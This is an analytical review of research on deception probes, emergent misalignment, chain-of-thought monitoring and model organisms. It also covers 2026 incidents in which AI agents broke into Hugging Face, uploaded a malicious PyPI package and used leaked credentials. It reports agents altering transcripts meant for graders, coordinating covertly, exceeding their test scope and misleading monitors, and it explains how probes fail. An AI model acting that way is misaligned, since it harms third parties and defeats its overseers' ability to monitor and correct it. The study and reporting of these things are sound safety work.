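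These longer tests measured behaviour rather than activations, so they cannot show whether a model stops representing the harm during a long task or still represents it but no longer refuses. To distinguish these cases, researchers would need to record both harm and refusal scores before each tool call, using directions that pass the 2024 check.

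## Other safety signals in reasoning models and agents, 2023 to 2026

Besides refusal, developers would like to read from a model's internals when it is lying, whether training has made it malicious, and why it chose a particular action. Researchers had promising early results on all of these, mostly in chat models, and have since repeated some of the work in reasoning models and agents.

### Deception probes in chat models

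In 2023, Pacchiardi and colleagues built a lie detector that used only a model's output. After a suspicious answer, they asked the model a fixed set of unrelated yes-or-no questions, then trained a classifier on the probabilities the model assigned to "yes" and "no". *Did you lie?* (Cooney, Africa and Irving, 2026) reports that this detector reached an AUROC of 0.76 on lies that served a goal.

Two years later, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues instructed Llama 3.3 70B to pretend to be either honest or deceptive, then gave it a factual statement presented as its own answer. They trained a linear probe to tell from the model's activations which instruction it had received. They left out the last five tokens of each statement so that the probe would detect the intention to deceive rather than whether the finished statement was true. According to Natarajan, Jain and colleagues in *One Probe Won't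 Catch Them All* (2026), the probe's AUROC exceeded 0.96 on tests in which a model concealed insider trading or deliberately did badly on a safety evaluation.

Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues also reported that the probe caught at least 96% of deceptive answers at a 1% false alarm rate. When Cooney and colleagues repeated the work, they found a discrepancy in the code that set the cutoff. Correcting it lowered the figure to 73.2% but did not affect the AUROC.

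The probe did much worse on a wider range of lies. Natarajan and colleagues refitted it in Gemma 2 9B and tested it on ten data sets, where its average AUROC was 0.689. It scored 0.984 on a game in which the model was told to lie, but 0.374, worse than guessing, on answers in which the model contradicted known facts under pressure. The wording of the two training instructions explained about 71% of the variation between probes, far more than the choice of layer or training facts. The best single wording raised the average to 0.721, and choosing the best wording for each data set in hindsight raised it to 0.797.

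Yet in nine of the ten cases, probes trained on examples from a data set scored at least 0.993 on new examples from the same set. The activations therefore contained the information, but a direction learned from one kind of lie often did poorly at detecting another. *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis* (2026) reports a similar pattern in Llama 3.3 70B. Probes trained on one of five kinds of truth worked on the others, but did poorly on sycophantic lies and on examples that set the truth against what the user expected. A probe trained on all the kinds together did well on all of them. The truthfulness direction that carried over well from base models to chat models had been tested only on short, plain statements.

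These failures occur partly because a probe can learn to detect something that merely accompanies lying in its training data. In *Probing and Steering for Safety-Relevant Behaviours in Large Language Models* (2026), most probes scored above 0.95 on a new data set built like the training data, with honest and deceptive examples that had identical answers and differed only in the system prompt. On a second set, where the answers differed, the best probe scored 0.706.

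Von Klinski, Lapuschkin and colleagues (2026), in *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors*, looked for such accompanying cues. They had Llama 3.3 70B play characters such as a flat-earther and collected its false answers, along with true answers it gave as an ordinary assistant. Most of the eight earlier probes separated the two with an AUROC of 0.86 to 0.94. When the researchers placed both kinds of answer after the same character prompt, the AUROC fell from 0.901 to 0.328 for a probe that reads the model's reply to "Did you lie?", and from 0.862 to 0.438 for one of the Goldowsky-Dill probes.

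In another test, a model had to put the answer to a sum in square brackets. The correct answer broke this rule and the wrong answer followed it. All but one of the earlier probes tended to rate the wrong answer as more truthful, and the exception usually gave inverted scores elsewhere. These probes had partly learned to detect whether an answer followed instructions. A new probe, trained partly on questions the model was told to get wrong, scored 0.976 when both answers followed the same character prompt. But in Gemma 4, the "Did you lie?" probe passed all three tests for misleading cues and still scored only 0.171 on the characters, so there are probably other cues that nobody has identified.

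It is debatable whether a false statement made in character is a lie. Von Klinski and colleagues counted it as one because a user sees the same false claim either way.

### Prompted and trained lies in reasoning models

Wang, Zhang and Sun (2025) ran an early test on reasoning models in *When Thinking LLMs Lie*. They threatened models with deletion for telling the truth and extracted a deception direction from the activations. This direction detected deception with 89% accuracy. Steering along it produced lies that fit the context in 40% of attempts, without a prompt to deceive. The method therefore worked on lies induced by a prompt, after being refitted to reasoning models.

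Lies that a model learned in training turned out to be harder to detect than lies it was prompted to tell. Cooney and colleagues, at the UK's AI Security Institute, first tested four detectors on prompted lies in 31 open models with 2 billion to 1 trillion parameters. All four tended to do better on more capable models. The researchers then made 13 model organisms, which are models trained to have a known behaviour, from two Qwen reasoning models with 27 billion parameters. One of these treated the user as a woman, using feminine forms when translating the user's words into French, but denied knowing the user's gender when asked.

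The researchers checked that their models held these beliefs. A model trained to say that the sky is green may have come to believe it or may have learned a reflex, and it isn't lying in either case. In most of seven earlier families of model organisms, the researchers found little evidence that the models held the beliefs they were supposed to be hiding, which makes both good and bad results from those models hard to interpret. For their own models, they kept only answers in which the chain of thought showed the belief, and they tested some of the models on tasks unlike the training data.

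The table compares prompted lies in the original Qwen models with trained lies in the model organisms. Balanced accuracy averages the share of lies caught and the share of honest answers passed, so guessing gives 0.5.

| Detector | Balanced accuracy, prompted | Balanced accuracy, trained | AUROC, prompted | AUROC, trained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Goldowsky-Dill probe | 0.85 | 0.52 | 0.91 | 0.75 |
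| "Did you lie?" probe | 0.81 | 0.65 | 0.87 | 0.75 |
| Unrelated questions | 0.85 | 0.50 | 0.93 | 0.62 |

The drop occurred even though the researchers had trained every detector separately on each model organism. The Goldowsky-Dill probe still ranked lies above honest answers fairly often (AUROC 0.75). Its balanced accuracy fell almost to chance because the researchers had set its cutoff on ordinary chat answers, and that cutoff no longer separated lies from honest answers.

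The two probes seem to have failed for different reasons. When the researchers instructed an unaltered model to keep the secret about gender, the Goldowsky-Dill probe did about as badly as on the trained version, so this kind of lie was hard for it to detect even without fine-tuning. The "Did you lie?" probe scored 0.85 on the instructed version, which suggests that fine-tuning caused its drop. The fourth detector, a language model that read the chain of thought, did best on trained lies, with a balanced accuracy of 0.82, but it had an advantage because the researchers had selected answers whose reasoning revealed the belief.

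### Deception probes for agents

Four months later, a broader training set and larger probes gave much better results. Hollinsworth, Spies and colleagues collected 163,016 transcripts of 28 types for *Telling FIBS* (2026), labelled by whether the model contradicted something it had been shown. Their largest probe was a small transformer that read activations from six layers and many tokens, whereas the earlier probes had read a single layer.

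They tested the probes on agents built on Qwen3.5-397B in SHADE-Arena, where an agent is given an ordinary task and, in some runs, secret instructions to do a second one. After each tool call, the researchers inserted a question about whether the agent had done anything the user did not ask for, and compared the probe's scores for "Yes" and "No". The best probe reached an AUROC of 0.987 on SHADE-Arena and 0.980 on BashArena, a second collection of agent tasks. The strongest language-model monitors that read only the agent's actions were slightly behind, at 0.977 and 0.976, but cost far more to run. The comparison excluded monitors that read the agent's reasoning, as well as some leading commercial models that blocked too many of the requests.

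The probes also worked on hidden goals, for which Cooney and colleagues had found earlier probes ineffective. In one test, two model organisms gave the same denial of having a particular goal, and one of them was lying. Their transcripts had the same structure, but a probe separated their activations with an AUROC of 0.995. The weak results in June were therefore at least partly due to the detectors. However, the SHADE-Arena agents were instructed to pursue their secret tasks, and only 5.5% of the training transcripts contained any reasoning.

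*AgentDecept* (Zhang, Yan and colleagues, October 2026) tests whether agents mislead users without being told to lie. The benchmark has 477 versions of everyday tasks in simulated apps, each with a source of pressure such as a corrupted file, a search limit or a conflicting order. In one run, an agent had to forward an email with a return label, but the attachment was unreadable. The agent wrote its own text file, gave it the original filename, and told the user it had sent the printable label. A language model compared each agent's reports with the record of what had happened. Among clear cases, it judged 24.8% of Gemini 3.1 Pro's runs deceptive, 1.7% of GPT-6 Astra's and none of Claude Opus 5's.

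The researchers could not read the activations of these closed models, so they replayed transcripts of Gemini agents through an open model, GLM-4.7-Flash, and trained new linear probes on its hidden states. The table shows how many deceptive runs the probes caught at three cutoffs, each defined by how often the probes wrongly flag a turn.

| Target | AUROC | 1% false alarms | 2% false alarms | 5% false alarms |
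|---|---|---|---|---|
| False claims | 0.979 | 18.9% | 56.8% | 100% |
| False claims, omissions and evasive wording | 0.943 | 17.9% | 35.9% | 74.4% |

Despite the high AUROC, the probes could raise too many false alarms in practice. Runs averaged 16 turns, so if errors were independent, a false-alarm rate of 1% per turn could flag about 15% of honest runs, and a rate of 5% could flag about 56%. The test also included only 37 runs with false claims. Gemini wrote the transcripts and GLM only read them, so the probes measure how GLM represents deception in text it reads, and cannot detect anything present only in Gemini's activations. This makes them closer to a text classifier than to the original deception probe.

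In all these studies, researchers trained new probes for each base model, so there is no evidence that a probe from an older model works unchanged on a newer one. Some probes did work on new tasks within the same model without retraining. The Goldowsky-Dill probe worked on insider trading, and the probes of Hollinsworth and colleagues worked on SHADE-Arena.

### Emergent misalignment and persona features

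In 2025, Betley and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o to write insecure code and found that it also gave malicious answers to unrelated questions, an effect they called emergent misalignment. At OpenAI, Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues got the same effect by training on incorrect advice about subjects such as health, law and car maintenance (*Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, 2025). When GPT-4o had been trained on bad car advice and was asked for ways to make money quickly, it made suggestions such as robbing a bank. Training on correct advice did not have this effect.

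To find the cause, the researchers trained a sparse autoencoder with 2.1 million features on GPT-4o's activations. They ran the model on 44 test questions before and after fine-tuning and computed, for each feature,

shift = average activation after fine-tuning − average activation before

They then steered the model with the 1,000 features whose activation had risen most. Ten of these strongly affected misalignment. Adding the strongest, which they called the toxic persona, could make the original GPT-4o misbehave, and subtracting it could suppress misbehaviour in the fine-tuned models. The feature was also more active in misaligned models than in aligned ones, and its activity sometimes signalled misalignment before behavioural tests did.

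The researchers also trained o3-mini, a reasoning model, with reinforcement learning that rewarded incorrect answers. It also became misaligned, more so in a version without safety training. Because reinforcement learning supplies only a score and no malicious text to imitate, the researchers suggested that the training may draw on something the model already represents. In its chain of thought, the model sometimes took on another identity, such as a "bad boy" persona. However, the steering experiments used GPT-4o, so they do not show that the same feature controls o3-mini. The effect was milder in a more realistic case, where models learned to cheat on real coding tasks. These models became more deceptive and more likely to sabotage oversight, but they did not become broadly misaligned.

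*Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features* (Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues, August 2026) repeated the feature search in four open chat models with 7 to 27 billion parameters. Fine-tuning on subtly harmful advice made 17% to 35% of the models' answers misaligned. In each model, the researchers found features for jailbreak characters, sarcasm and manipulation that had become more active.

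One feature of Gemma 3 27B responds to attempts to make an assistant "uncensored" or "evil". Steering with it made 62% of the model's answers misaligned, more than fine-tuning did, but this was by far the largest result. Only a fifth of the hand-picked features caused misalignment, and Llama and Qwen had the fewest that did. In the three smaller models, the hand-picked features produced an average of 2% to 5% misaligned answers at their most effective steering strength, compared with at most 0.2% for random features. The OpenAI result therefore held up after refitting, although the size of the effect varied widely between models.

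Steering could also reduce misalignment in the fine-tuned models, in some cases to about 1%. But in Qwen and Gemma 2, steering the features that were best at causing misalignment did not reliably remove it, so a feature that can produce misbehaviour is not always responsible for it in a particular model.

Vetter and colleagues also searched a million web documents for text that activated these features, and found many stories about villains and domination. Fine-tuning on questions and answers that a language model had written from the same material reliably caused emergent misalignment, but fine-tuning on the documents themselves did not. The form of the training text seems to matter as well as its subject, so filtering out such stories might not prevent emergent misalignment.

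Wang and colleagues found that just 200 harmless examples eliminated emergent misalignment in a model trained on insecure code, but they measured this with chat questions. MacDiarmid and colleagues found in 2025 that later fine-tuning fixed a misaligned model's behaviour in chat-like contexts but not in agent tasks, as Brazilek and Tidmarsh recount in *Alignment midtraining for animals* (2026). Refusals in chat also often fail to carry over to tool use. Both studies of persona features graded chat answers too, so it is not yet known whether the same features control what a model does with tools.

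### The chain of thought as evidence

When a reasoning model writes out its plans, a monitor can look for bad intentions without a probe. In 2025, Korbak and colleagues described this as a new and fragile opportunity for AI safety. In the o3-mini experiment, for example, the model named its adopted persona in its reasoning. But written reasoning can also mislead, as when a distilled model often wrote "wait" out of habit rather than doubt.

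Davies and Bearman (2026), in *Transparency Disclosures for Chain-of-Thought Monitorability*, set out five conditions for this kind of monitoring:

1. The model must need to write its reasoning down to do complex tasks.
2. People must be able to read what it writes.
3. The text must reflect the computation that produced the answer.
4. The monitor must catch harmful behaviour.
5. Reading the reasoning must reveal more than watching the model's actions alone.

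The first condition weakened in 2026. OpenAI reported in September that GPT-6 Astra showed "a substantial decrease in chain-of-thought monitorability" and could do a "greatly expanded" set of tasks without any chain of thought. Anthropic raised similar concerns about its own models, especially its most powerful class, Mythos. Google DeepMind said that Gemini 4 Argon was harder to monitor than its predecessors, although its reasoning was still legible and informative.

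The chain of thought of a model that needs less written reasoning may be accurate but omit the step a monitor needs to see, even if the model isn't hiding anything. Training can make this worse, because penalizing bad intentions in the text may teach a model to stop writing them while still acting on them.

The change may be partly architectural. News reports said that GPT-6 Astra runs the same layers repeatedly before producing each token, but OpenAI has not confirmed this. Researchers got contradictory readings when they tried to decode the hidden states of Huginn, the small experimental model with this design. If leading models adopt the design, developers will depend more on methods that read activations, which have been tested least on this kind of model.

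In 2026, OpenAI agents broke into the model-sharing platform Hugging Face during an evaluation, and OpenAI later said that its chain-of-thought monitor would probably have caught them if it had been running.

Three developers have now reported a change in the same direction, but outsiders cannot compare its size because the developers mostly used private tests and have no common standard. Davies and Bearman proposed one indicator for each of the five conditions and found that no developer had published all five, though each had been published by at least one developer. They recommend giving qualified outsiders access to the raw reasoning and relevant details of the architecture so they can check whether a model still needs to reason in text.

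### Results from deliberately altered models

Researchers rarely have natural examples of a model with a secret goal, so many of these results come from model organisms. *The Model Organism Lottery* found that equally strong quirks could be much easier or harder to detect depending on how a model had acquired them. Each model had about 1 billion parameters and one of three harmless quirks: false beliefs about baking cakes, a preference for Italian food, or a habit of mentioning submarines when discussing the military.

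One of the techniques was an activation oracle, a language model trained to answer questions about another model's activations. It led to the correct quirk 41.1% of the time in models that had learned the quirk directly. The researchers also trained 96 distilled models on the outputs of teacher models that showed a quirk. In these distilled models, the success rate fell to 16.3% when the teacher had been trained to have the quirk, and to 5.6% when the teacher had learned from preferences between pairs of answers.

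Quirks were also hard to find when the researchers built them into a model's original preference training instead of adding them afterwards, which is closer to how an unwanted behaviour might arise in practice. Mixing in unrelated training data had no consistent effect. In eight comparisons with the activation oracle, it made the quirk harder to find in two, easier in two, and little different in four. Changing the order of the training data also had little effect, so the differences between training methods were not just noise.

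Hollinsworth and colleagues detected hidden goals almost perfectly, but their result might therefore not carry over to goals that a model acquired differently. The failures that Cooney and colleagues found might not carry over either. Their model organisms learned from edited transcripts of a model following instructions, and they warn that such models may still resemble prompted ones internally. Lies that developed during reinforcement learning could look different.

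The best results in *The Model Organism Lottery* also usually required comparing the altered model with its original. The search for persona features relied on a similar comparison. Developers can make such a comparison when they have a copy from before the training that caused a problem, but they may not know which copy that is, or may not have a clean one.

Zhang and colleagues looked for deception that arose during ordinary tasks instead of planting it. This meant they could not be certain what the agent believed, and they counted a report as deceptive if it materially misled the user. Researchers who do use model organisms can get stronger evidence by planting the same behaviour in several ways, at matched strength, and reporting how much the results vary. But the 2026 experiment covered only small models and harmless quirks, and none of its seven training methods used reinforcement learning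 with automatically checked rewards, which produced R1-Zero.

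## The argument over protection from unknown failures, 2019 to 2026

Detectors for refusal and deception look for something that researchers named in advance. Future systems may also fail in ways that nobody has named, and some researchers hope that a general understanding of networks will help with those failures too. Their argument needs three premises:

1. Some of what researchers know about today's networks will still hold after the next change in architecture or training.
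2. A failure that nobody foresaw will show up in something which that knowledge covers.
3. People will have enough access and time to refit their tools, interpret the results and act.

The protection works only if all three hold in the same case. If each had a 70% chance of holding and they were independent, it would work about a third of the time (0.7 × 0.7 × 0.7 = 0.34).

The first two premises are also in tension. Some of the most durable findings come from learning mechanics, but they concern quantities such as loss and curvature, which could look the same in a safe model and a dangerous one. A probe for lies is closer to the failure people worry about, but it is more likely to need refitting, and there are no examples of an unforeseen failure to refit it on.

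### Early positions, 2019 to 2025

Chris Olah, one of the researchers behind the work on curve detectors, made an early case for protection from unknown failures, which Evan Hubinger (2019) reported in *Chris Olah's views on AGI safety*. Olah wanted to reverse-engineer trained networks to work out in detail what they had learned. Developers could then audit a system before releasing it. If they found it had learned something dangerous, they could discard it and try again. They could also use this understanding to design safer systems, or to gain knowledge from a network without letting it act.

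An audit of this kind doesn't need a list of known failures, because the auditor reads whatever the network contains. But the audit must be nearly complete, because an auditor who understands 90% of a network can't rule out a dangerous mechanism in the other 10%.

In Hubinger's account, Olah expected the difficulty of understanding networks to rise and fall as they become more capable. Very simple models are easy to understand, and somewhat stronger ones are confusing because their concepts are half formed. Models near human ability are clearer again because they use concepts that people share. Networks far beyond that level may use concepts that people don't have, and people could then fail to understand them just when they become most dangerous.

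Charbel-Raphaël Segerie (2023) went through the proposed benefits of interpretability one by one in *Against Almost Every Theory of Impact of Interpretability*. He argued that, for most of them, interpretability either could not deliver the benefit or was not the best way to get it. He was particularly doubtful about using interpretability to audit models for deception or to predict what future systems would do.

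In the same year, Nate Soares questioned whether a failure must show up inside the network. In *Deep Deceptiveness*, he argued that a system could come to deceive people by combining individually harmless thoughts, because deception is often a useful strategy. An auditor who looked for a part of the network devoted to deception would find nothing, since the behaviour would arise only when the system worked on certain problems. The argument is hypothetical, but agents make it more relevant because they work through thousands of steps, and what they do late in a task depends on what they read and did earlier.

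Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, was more hopeful. He wrote in *The Urgency of Interpretability* (2025) that recent advances had opened up the possibility of understanding AI systems before they became overwhelmingly powerful. On this view, the main uncertainty is whether researchers will finish in time.

Steven Byrnes disputed the premise that understanding of current AI systems will carry over to future ones. In *Foom & Doom* (2025), he argued that language models will not lead to AI that far exceeds human ability. He expects such AI to come from a different kind of algorithm, closer to how the brain learns, and thinks a small group could develop it with little warning. If so, most technical safety work on language models would not apply to that AI.

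### What the record can say about the next shift

The retests support the premise that understanding carries over, but only across modest changes. Refusal directions still worked in reasoning models after refitting, and a refitted direction recovered about half of the accuracy that one model lost when it had tools. But all these models are large networks trained by gradient descent, mostly on text that people wrote. None of the past shifts was of the kind Byrnes expects, so the retests can't settle whether understanding would carry over if he is right.

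Some knowledge might survive even that shift. The edge filters in image networks, for instance, seem to depend more on natural images than on the network that learns the filters, so a different learning algorithm trained on similar images might arrive at similar features. But knowing how a system detects edges would help little in predicting what it will try to achieve.

A finding can also fail when the network stays the same. Henry (2026), in *Unread, Not Unreadable*, mentions a unit in BERT that seemed to encode one simple concept. In 2021, researchers found that the pattern did not hold on a different data set. Anyone relying on an old finding therefore has to check it on new kinds of input as well as in new models.

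### Google DeepMind's pragmatic turn

In 2025, Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind, one of the founders of the effort to reverse-engineer neural networks, told the interviewer Robert Wiblin that the most ambitious version of that effort was probably dead. He saw no way to understand deeply and reliably what AI systems are thinking.

That December, Nanda, Engels and colleagues (2025) announced in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* that their team had given up the goal of near-complete reverse-engineering and would instead work directly on problems that matter for the safety of advanced AI. They wrote that most existing techniques "struggle on today's important behaviours", which involve large models, complex environments, agents and long chains of thought. They allowed that ambitious reverse-engineering might succeed with more time and investment, and they did not say that it was useless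 or should stop.

One reason for the change was the team's experience with sparse autoencoders. The team had spent much of 2024 trying to make autoencoders reconstruct activations more accurately with fewer features. They improved on both measures but learned little about whether autoencoders were useful, because nobody knew what a given reconstruction error meant. They learned more from their test on harmful requests, where simple probes did better than autoencoders.

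They therefore recommend that every project have a proxy task, a measurable task that stands in for the real goal. Success on a good proxy task should make the researchers more confident that they are closer to the goal. The team still welcomes projects driven by curiosity, but wants them grounded in such tasks before long.

Their main example of useful work came from Anthropic. Claude Sonnet 4.5 took the misaligned action in none of 100 scenarios designed to elicit it, but in more than 80% of them its output mentioned a suspicion that it was being tested. Anthropic's researchers found directions in the model's activations that seemed to represent this suspicion. Some were the difference between the activations for "The following is a fictional scenario" and "The following is a real scenario". Henry recounts that steering the model away from these directions reduced the suspicion expressed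 in its output. With some of them, steering also raised the rate of misaligned action to as much as 8% or 9%, although most settings gave rates between 0% and 5%. Random directions had neither effect.

Even the highest of these rates was slightly below the previous model's rate of about 11%, and Anthropic thought that recognizing a test mostly reminded the model of its principles. Still, the test alone had given a falsely reassuring rate of zero, and a difference of means was enough to correct it. Nanda's talk *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*, given just after the announcement, opens with this case as one that shaped the team's thinking.

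The case is weaker evidence that unforeseen failures can be caught. The researchers knew which concept to look for because the model's output had stated a suspicion that it was being tested, and they could write sentences that expressed that concept. They would not have had this clue if the model had recognized tests without mentioning them.

### Replies in defence of ambitious understanding

In a comment on the announcement, the researcher Richard Ngo objected to choosing research by its expected impact. He argued that the most important discoveries come from open-ended curiosity, and that it is almost impossible to predict how they will matter. Newton and Darwin could not have foreseen how mechanics and evolution would change the world, especially before they had the theories. Ngo feared that researchers were giving up on a real science of intelligence before they knew what they would lose.

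Other commenters replied that most progress comes from incremental work, and that such work could reduce the risk substantially without solving the whole problem. One pointed out that curiosity had also driven much of the progress in AI that now worries people. A long-standing critic of reverse-engineering welcomed the change and thought the field should have foreseen it.

*The Pragmatic Interpretability Trap* (2026) objects more specifically that the pragmatic approach compares methods that read a model's internals with methods that only watch behaviour, which don't have the extra overhead of reading internals. The essay argues that the surviving projects are therefore the ones that improved a score, whether or not anyone understood more. It concludes that researchers should commit either to understanding the model or to improving the metric.

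This objection matters most for unknown failures, because researchers design proxy tasks around problems they already know. A field that follows these tasks closely will get better at known problems. But the experience with autoencoders shows that a group lacking such tasks can work for months without finding out whether its understanding is real.

Blind tests partly solve this problem. One team plants a hidden behaviour in a model, and another tries to find it without knowing what it is. The task resembles the search for an unforeseen failure but has a clear score. However, *The Model Organism Lottery* showed that success depends heavily on how the model acquired the behaviour, and nobody knows how a future failure will arise.

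Work on ambitious understanding has also continued. According to Henry, Goodfire's 2026 essay *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* claimed that most neurons can now be understood in models with up to trillions of parameters. If true, this would weaken one of Google DeepMind's reasons for changing course. So far, the numbers come from preliminary audits, and the only example from a model with more than a trillion parameters is a hand-picked part of that model.

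### OpenAI's July incident

Two sets of incidents in 2026 tested whether people would have the access and time to investigate a failure. In July, OpenAI agents taking a cybersecurity test broke into Hugging Face. METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI systems, investigated with Redwood Research, a safety research group. According to Henry, the investigators spent six days at OpenAI and worked mainly from about 1,300 transcripts of the agents' written reasoning and from a message board the agents had used.

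METR's August 2026 report found that about 1,200 supposedly isolated agents had communicated on the board and about 700 had joined the attack. They seemed mainly to be trying to learn how the test was scored. Transcripts can thus reveal a great deal, including coordination that a probe on a single model might not show.

However, the transcripts were not fully reliable. The agents had looked for ways to alter or delete them because they expected a grader to read them. METR found small successful alterations in about 7% of the transcripts it checked, and could not rule out that it had missed better ones.

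The investigators also could not run the main model. OpenAI told them that its own researchers did not have access to it either. So nobody could change a detail of the situation and see whether the agents still attacked. Henry adds that the words "activation" and "interpretability" do not appear in METR's 91 pages, and concludes that, as far as the reports show, nobody examined the model's internals. He blames this partly on the tools, which are still immature for episodes this long and complex.

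### Anthropic's incidents and the first diagnosis

On July 30, Anthropic reported three incidents in which Claude models had gained unauthorized access to real computer systems, and it later found a fourth. All four happened in exercises where a model had to break into a fictional company's machines and retrieve hidden data. The instructions said there was no internet access, but a configuration error had left the connection open.

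In the most serious case, Claude Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious software package to PyPI, the public collection from which most Python programs are installed. Fifteen outside machines installed it. One of them leaked its credentials, which the model used to enter a security company's database.

Anthropic at first described the incidents as closer to operational failures. Mythos 5 had repeatedly written that it was in a simulation, so it seemed to have attacked real systems by mistake. By the end of August, Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) also named two problems in the models themselves: motivated reasoning and a willingness to do harm in pursuit of a narrow task. Anthropic withdrew the first diagnosis in a longer assessment in September, writing that it should not have based such strong claims about the model's beliefs on the model's own statements.

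Unlike the investigators at OpenAI, Anthropic's researchers could run the model again. They could also edit the transcript, ask the model questions at any point and read its activations. The table shows their main results for Mythos 5.

| Method | Result |
|---|---|
| Reading the chain of thought | The model treated the evidence in front of it as real in 1% of actions |
| Showing the same evidence to fresh copies, one piece at a time | The copies judged 79% of it to come from real systems |
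| Adding signs that the internet was real, just before the model committed to the upload | Statements that the target might be real rose from 11% to 88%, but about 45% of reruns still acted outside the exercise |
| Stating outright that the host was on the public internet | No rerun uploaded the package by the original route |
| Asking whether its actions did real harm | 13% of answers admitted possible harm, or 27% when the question was described as private |

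These experiments changed the diagnosis. The fresh copies showed that the model could recognize the evidence, and the edited transcripts showed that moderate doubt did not make it stop. The researchers also inserted a reminder that only the named systems were part of the exercise. The model stopped in 90% of reruns when the reminder came last, but in only 40% when three of the model's own turns followed it. The reminder became less effective in this way in all three incidents that they studied closely.

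### What the internal evidence added

Anthropic also used two tools to look for doubts that the model had not written down. The template lens measures how closely an activation resembles the average activation just before a given word. When the model described its surroundings as simulated, activations resembling those before words such as "perhaps" appeared at 11.6% of token positions, compared with 8.2% in a matched control. The second tool, a natural language autoencoder, turns an activation into a paragraph of text. The model's reasoning described the environment as simulated in 234 actions, and for 44 of these (19%) the autoencoder's text indicated that the environment was real.

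Anthropic called this evidence inconclusive on its own, and that seems right. The difference on the first tool is small, and the second figure has no control for comparison. The model was also reading output from real websites, so its activations could carry information about a real page without the model having drawn any conclusion from it. Probes have the same weakness. The autoencoder can also produce false descriptions. *The Pragmatic Interpretability Trap* makes this objection to such tools and adds that nobody can trace which part of an activation led to a given description.

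The researchers then looked for signs that the models were making excuses. They counted a sign only if it appeared in at least three of five runs of the tool, and found such signs in 103 of 2,430 answers (4%) in which Mythos 5 called its actions harmless. They point out that a description such as "building a justification for continuing" may only summarize the text.

The researchers had a better comparison for an internal research model that had broken into another company's systems. They asked it whether it would continue if it were certain that its target was real. In 210 answers the model said it would not but then carried on with the task, and 10 of these answers showed the signal. The researchers found no reliable signal in answers where the model accepted that the target was real and stopped. But this comparison may be too small to be informative. Only 15 of the answers in which the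 model said it would stop were not followed by more work on the task. If those were the comparison group, there would be about an even chance of finding no signal among them even if the true rate were the same as in the 210.

The internal evidence supported the same conclusion as the reruns but added little. Anthropic trusts written reasoning and answers to questions the most, because researchers have more experience interpreting them. Being able to rerun the model was the main advantage over the OpenAI investigation, and reading its activations made less difference.

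Internal evidence could still matter more for monitoring. Anthropic tested a language model as a monitor that reads transcripts after the fact. The monitor flagged only about 1% of Mythos 5's actions, because Mythos 5's reasoning led it to treat the actions as if nothing real was at stake. When the researchers gave it only the actions and their results, it flagged about 50%.

Here the biased reasoning misled both the model and the monitor. In a passage that Henry quotes, Nanda argues that interpretability is useful as one layer of defence as long as its errors are not correlated with those of the other layers. Suppose two monitors each miss 20% of incidents. If their errors are unrelated, only 4% of incidents get past both, but if they miss the same incidents, 20% still do. A monitor that reads activations does not have to rely on the model's written explanation, but it may miss incidents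 for other reasons. Henry cites an experiment in which researchers reduced a probe's detection rate to zero, although they needed access to the probe or control over the model's training.

### Whether the failure was foreseeable

The incidents are an easier test than a truly unknown failure, because Anthropic had already seen milder forms of both problems. In a business simulation, for example, Claude Fable 5 had made excuses for fixing prices after calling the practice unethical. Still, the company's tests before release had not revealed anything this severe. None of them had combined conflicting signs of whether the situation was real with a task the model could not complete within the rules.

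A failure with an unexpected cause can still produce a familiar kind of harm. Anthropic's classifiers for cyberattacks were off during these exercises, which are simulated attacks. When the researchers later ran the classifiers on the three main incidents, each one flagged more than 40% of the model's turns, and a single flag is enough to end a session. The classifiers could catch the attack without anyone understanding why it happened. This somewhat supports the premise that existing knowledge will cover unforeseen failures, but only for failures that end in a harm people already watch for.

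The best clue to the cause came from comparing versions of the model. Anthropic had trained one version of Mythos 5 partly on tasks designed to teach it where to stop, for example by rewarding it for accepting that a task was impossible. It released a version trained without those tasks because staff found that version more usable. The researchers later took a copy from the middle of training and trained it further on a broader set of such tasks. On a scale of 1 to 10 for biased reasoning, where lower is better, the copy averaged 5.2 before the extra training and 2.8 after it, while the released model averaged 4.1. Anthropic now calls leaving out the tasks a mistake, but it did not find a single root cause.

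Newer models did better in a simulated version of the exercise. Mythos 5 did something severely harmful in 82% of runs, compared with 31% for Claude Opus 5 and 33% for Claude Mythos 5.1. However, the newer models did so only after stating that the environment was simulated, which was true in this test. The result is therefore weaker evidence of how they would behave on the real internet.

The behaviour also occurred outside the faulty set-up, in tests where the UK's AI Security Institute had given Mythos 5 internet access on purpose. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that in nine of 43 runs, the model took actions beyond the scope of the test that affected real people and organisations.

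### Time and access

People had less time to respond than the argument assumes. Each run in Anthropic's four incidents took 10 to 34 hours of active work. The earliest was in January, and Anthropic discovered it in August. The analysis that changed the diagnosis came about six weeks after the first public report. That is soon enough to improve the next model but too late to stop an attack. PyPI removed the malicious package in less than an hour without knowing anything about the model behind it.

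Outside reviewers' access depended on the developer. Anthropic agreed to give METR transcripts and interviews with staff for at least eight weeks so that METR could check Anthropic's account. At OpenAI, the visit lasted six days and the main model was unavailable. Outsiders who want to forecast the next failure also have limited access to evidence. Henry reports that the alignment researcher Paul Christiano said in a November lecture that the necessary evidence is "closely held proprietary information" inside AI companies, so the public has to rely on a few outside reviewers.

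Together, the two cases show that an investigation needs reliable transcripts, a working copy of the model, and earlier versions to compare it with. A general theory of networks can't replace any of these. But developers can decide to keep them before a failure happens, without knowing what the failure will be.

### METR's review of Anthropic's risk report

In October 2026, METR published a review of Anthropic's claim that, as of July, its models' misalignment posed a low risk of catastrophic harm. METR's best guess was that the claim was correct, but mainly because the models' capabilities were limited, not because of safeguards or alignment training. It called Anthropic's risk report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment". Examples that Anthropic had withheld from the public version also led METR to think that the company's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence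 suggested.

METR was not confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk if it existed. This is a serious problem for the argument, because the same methods would have to reveal unforeseen failures. Limited capability also protects people whether or not anyone understands the model, but that protection shrinks as models become more capable. If METR is right, the low risk did not yet depend on understanding the models.

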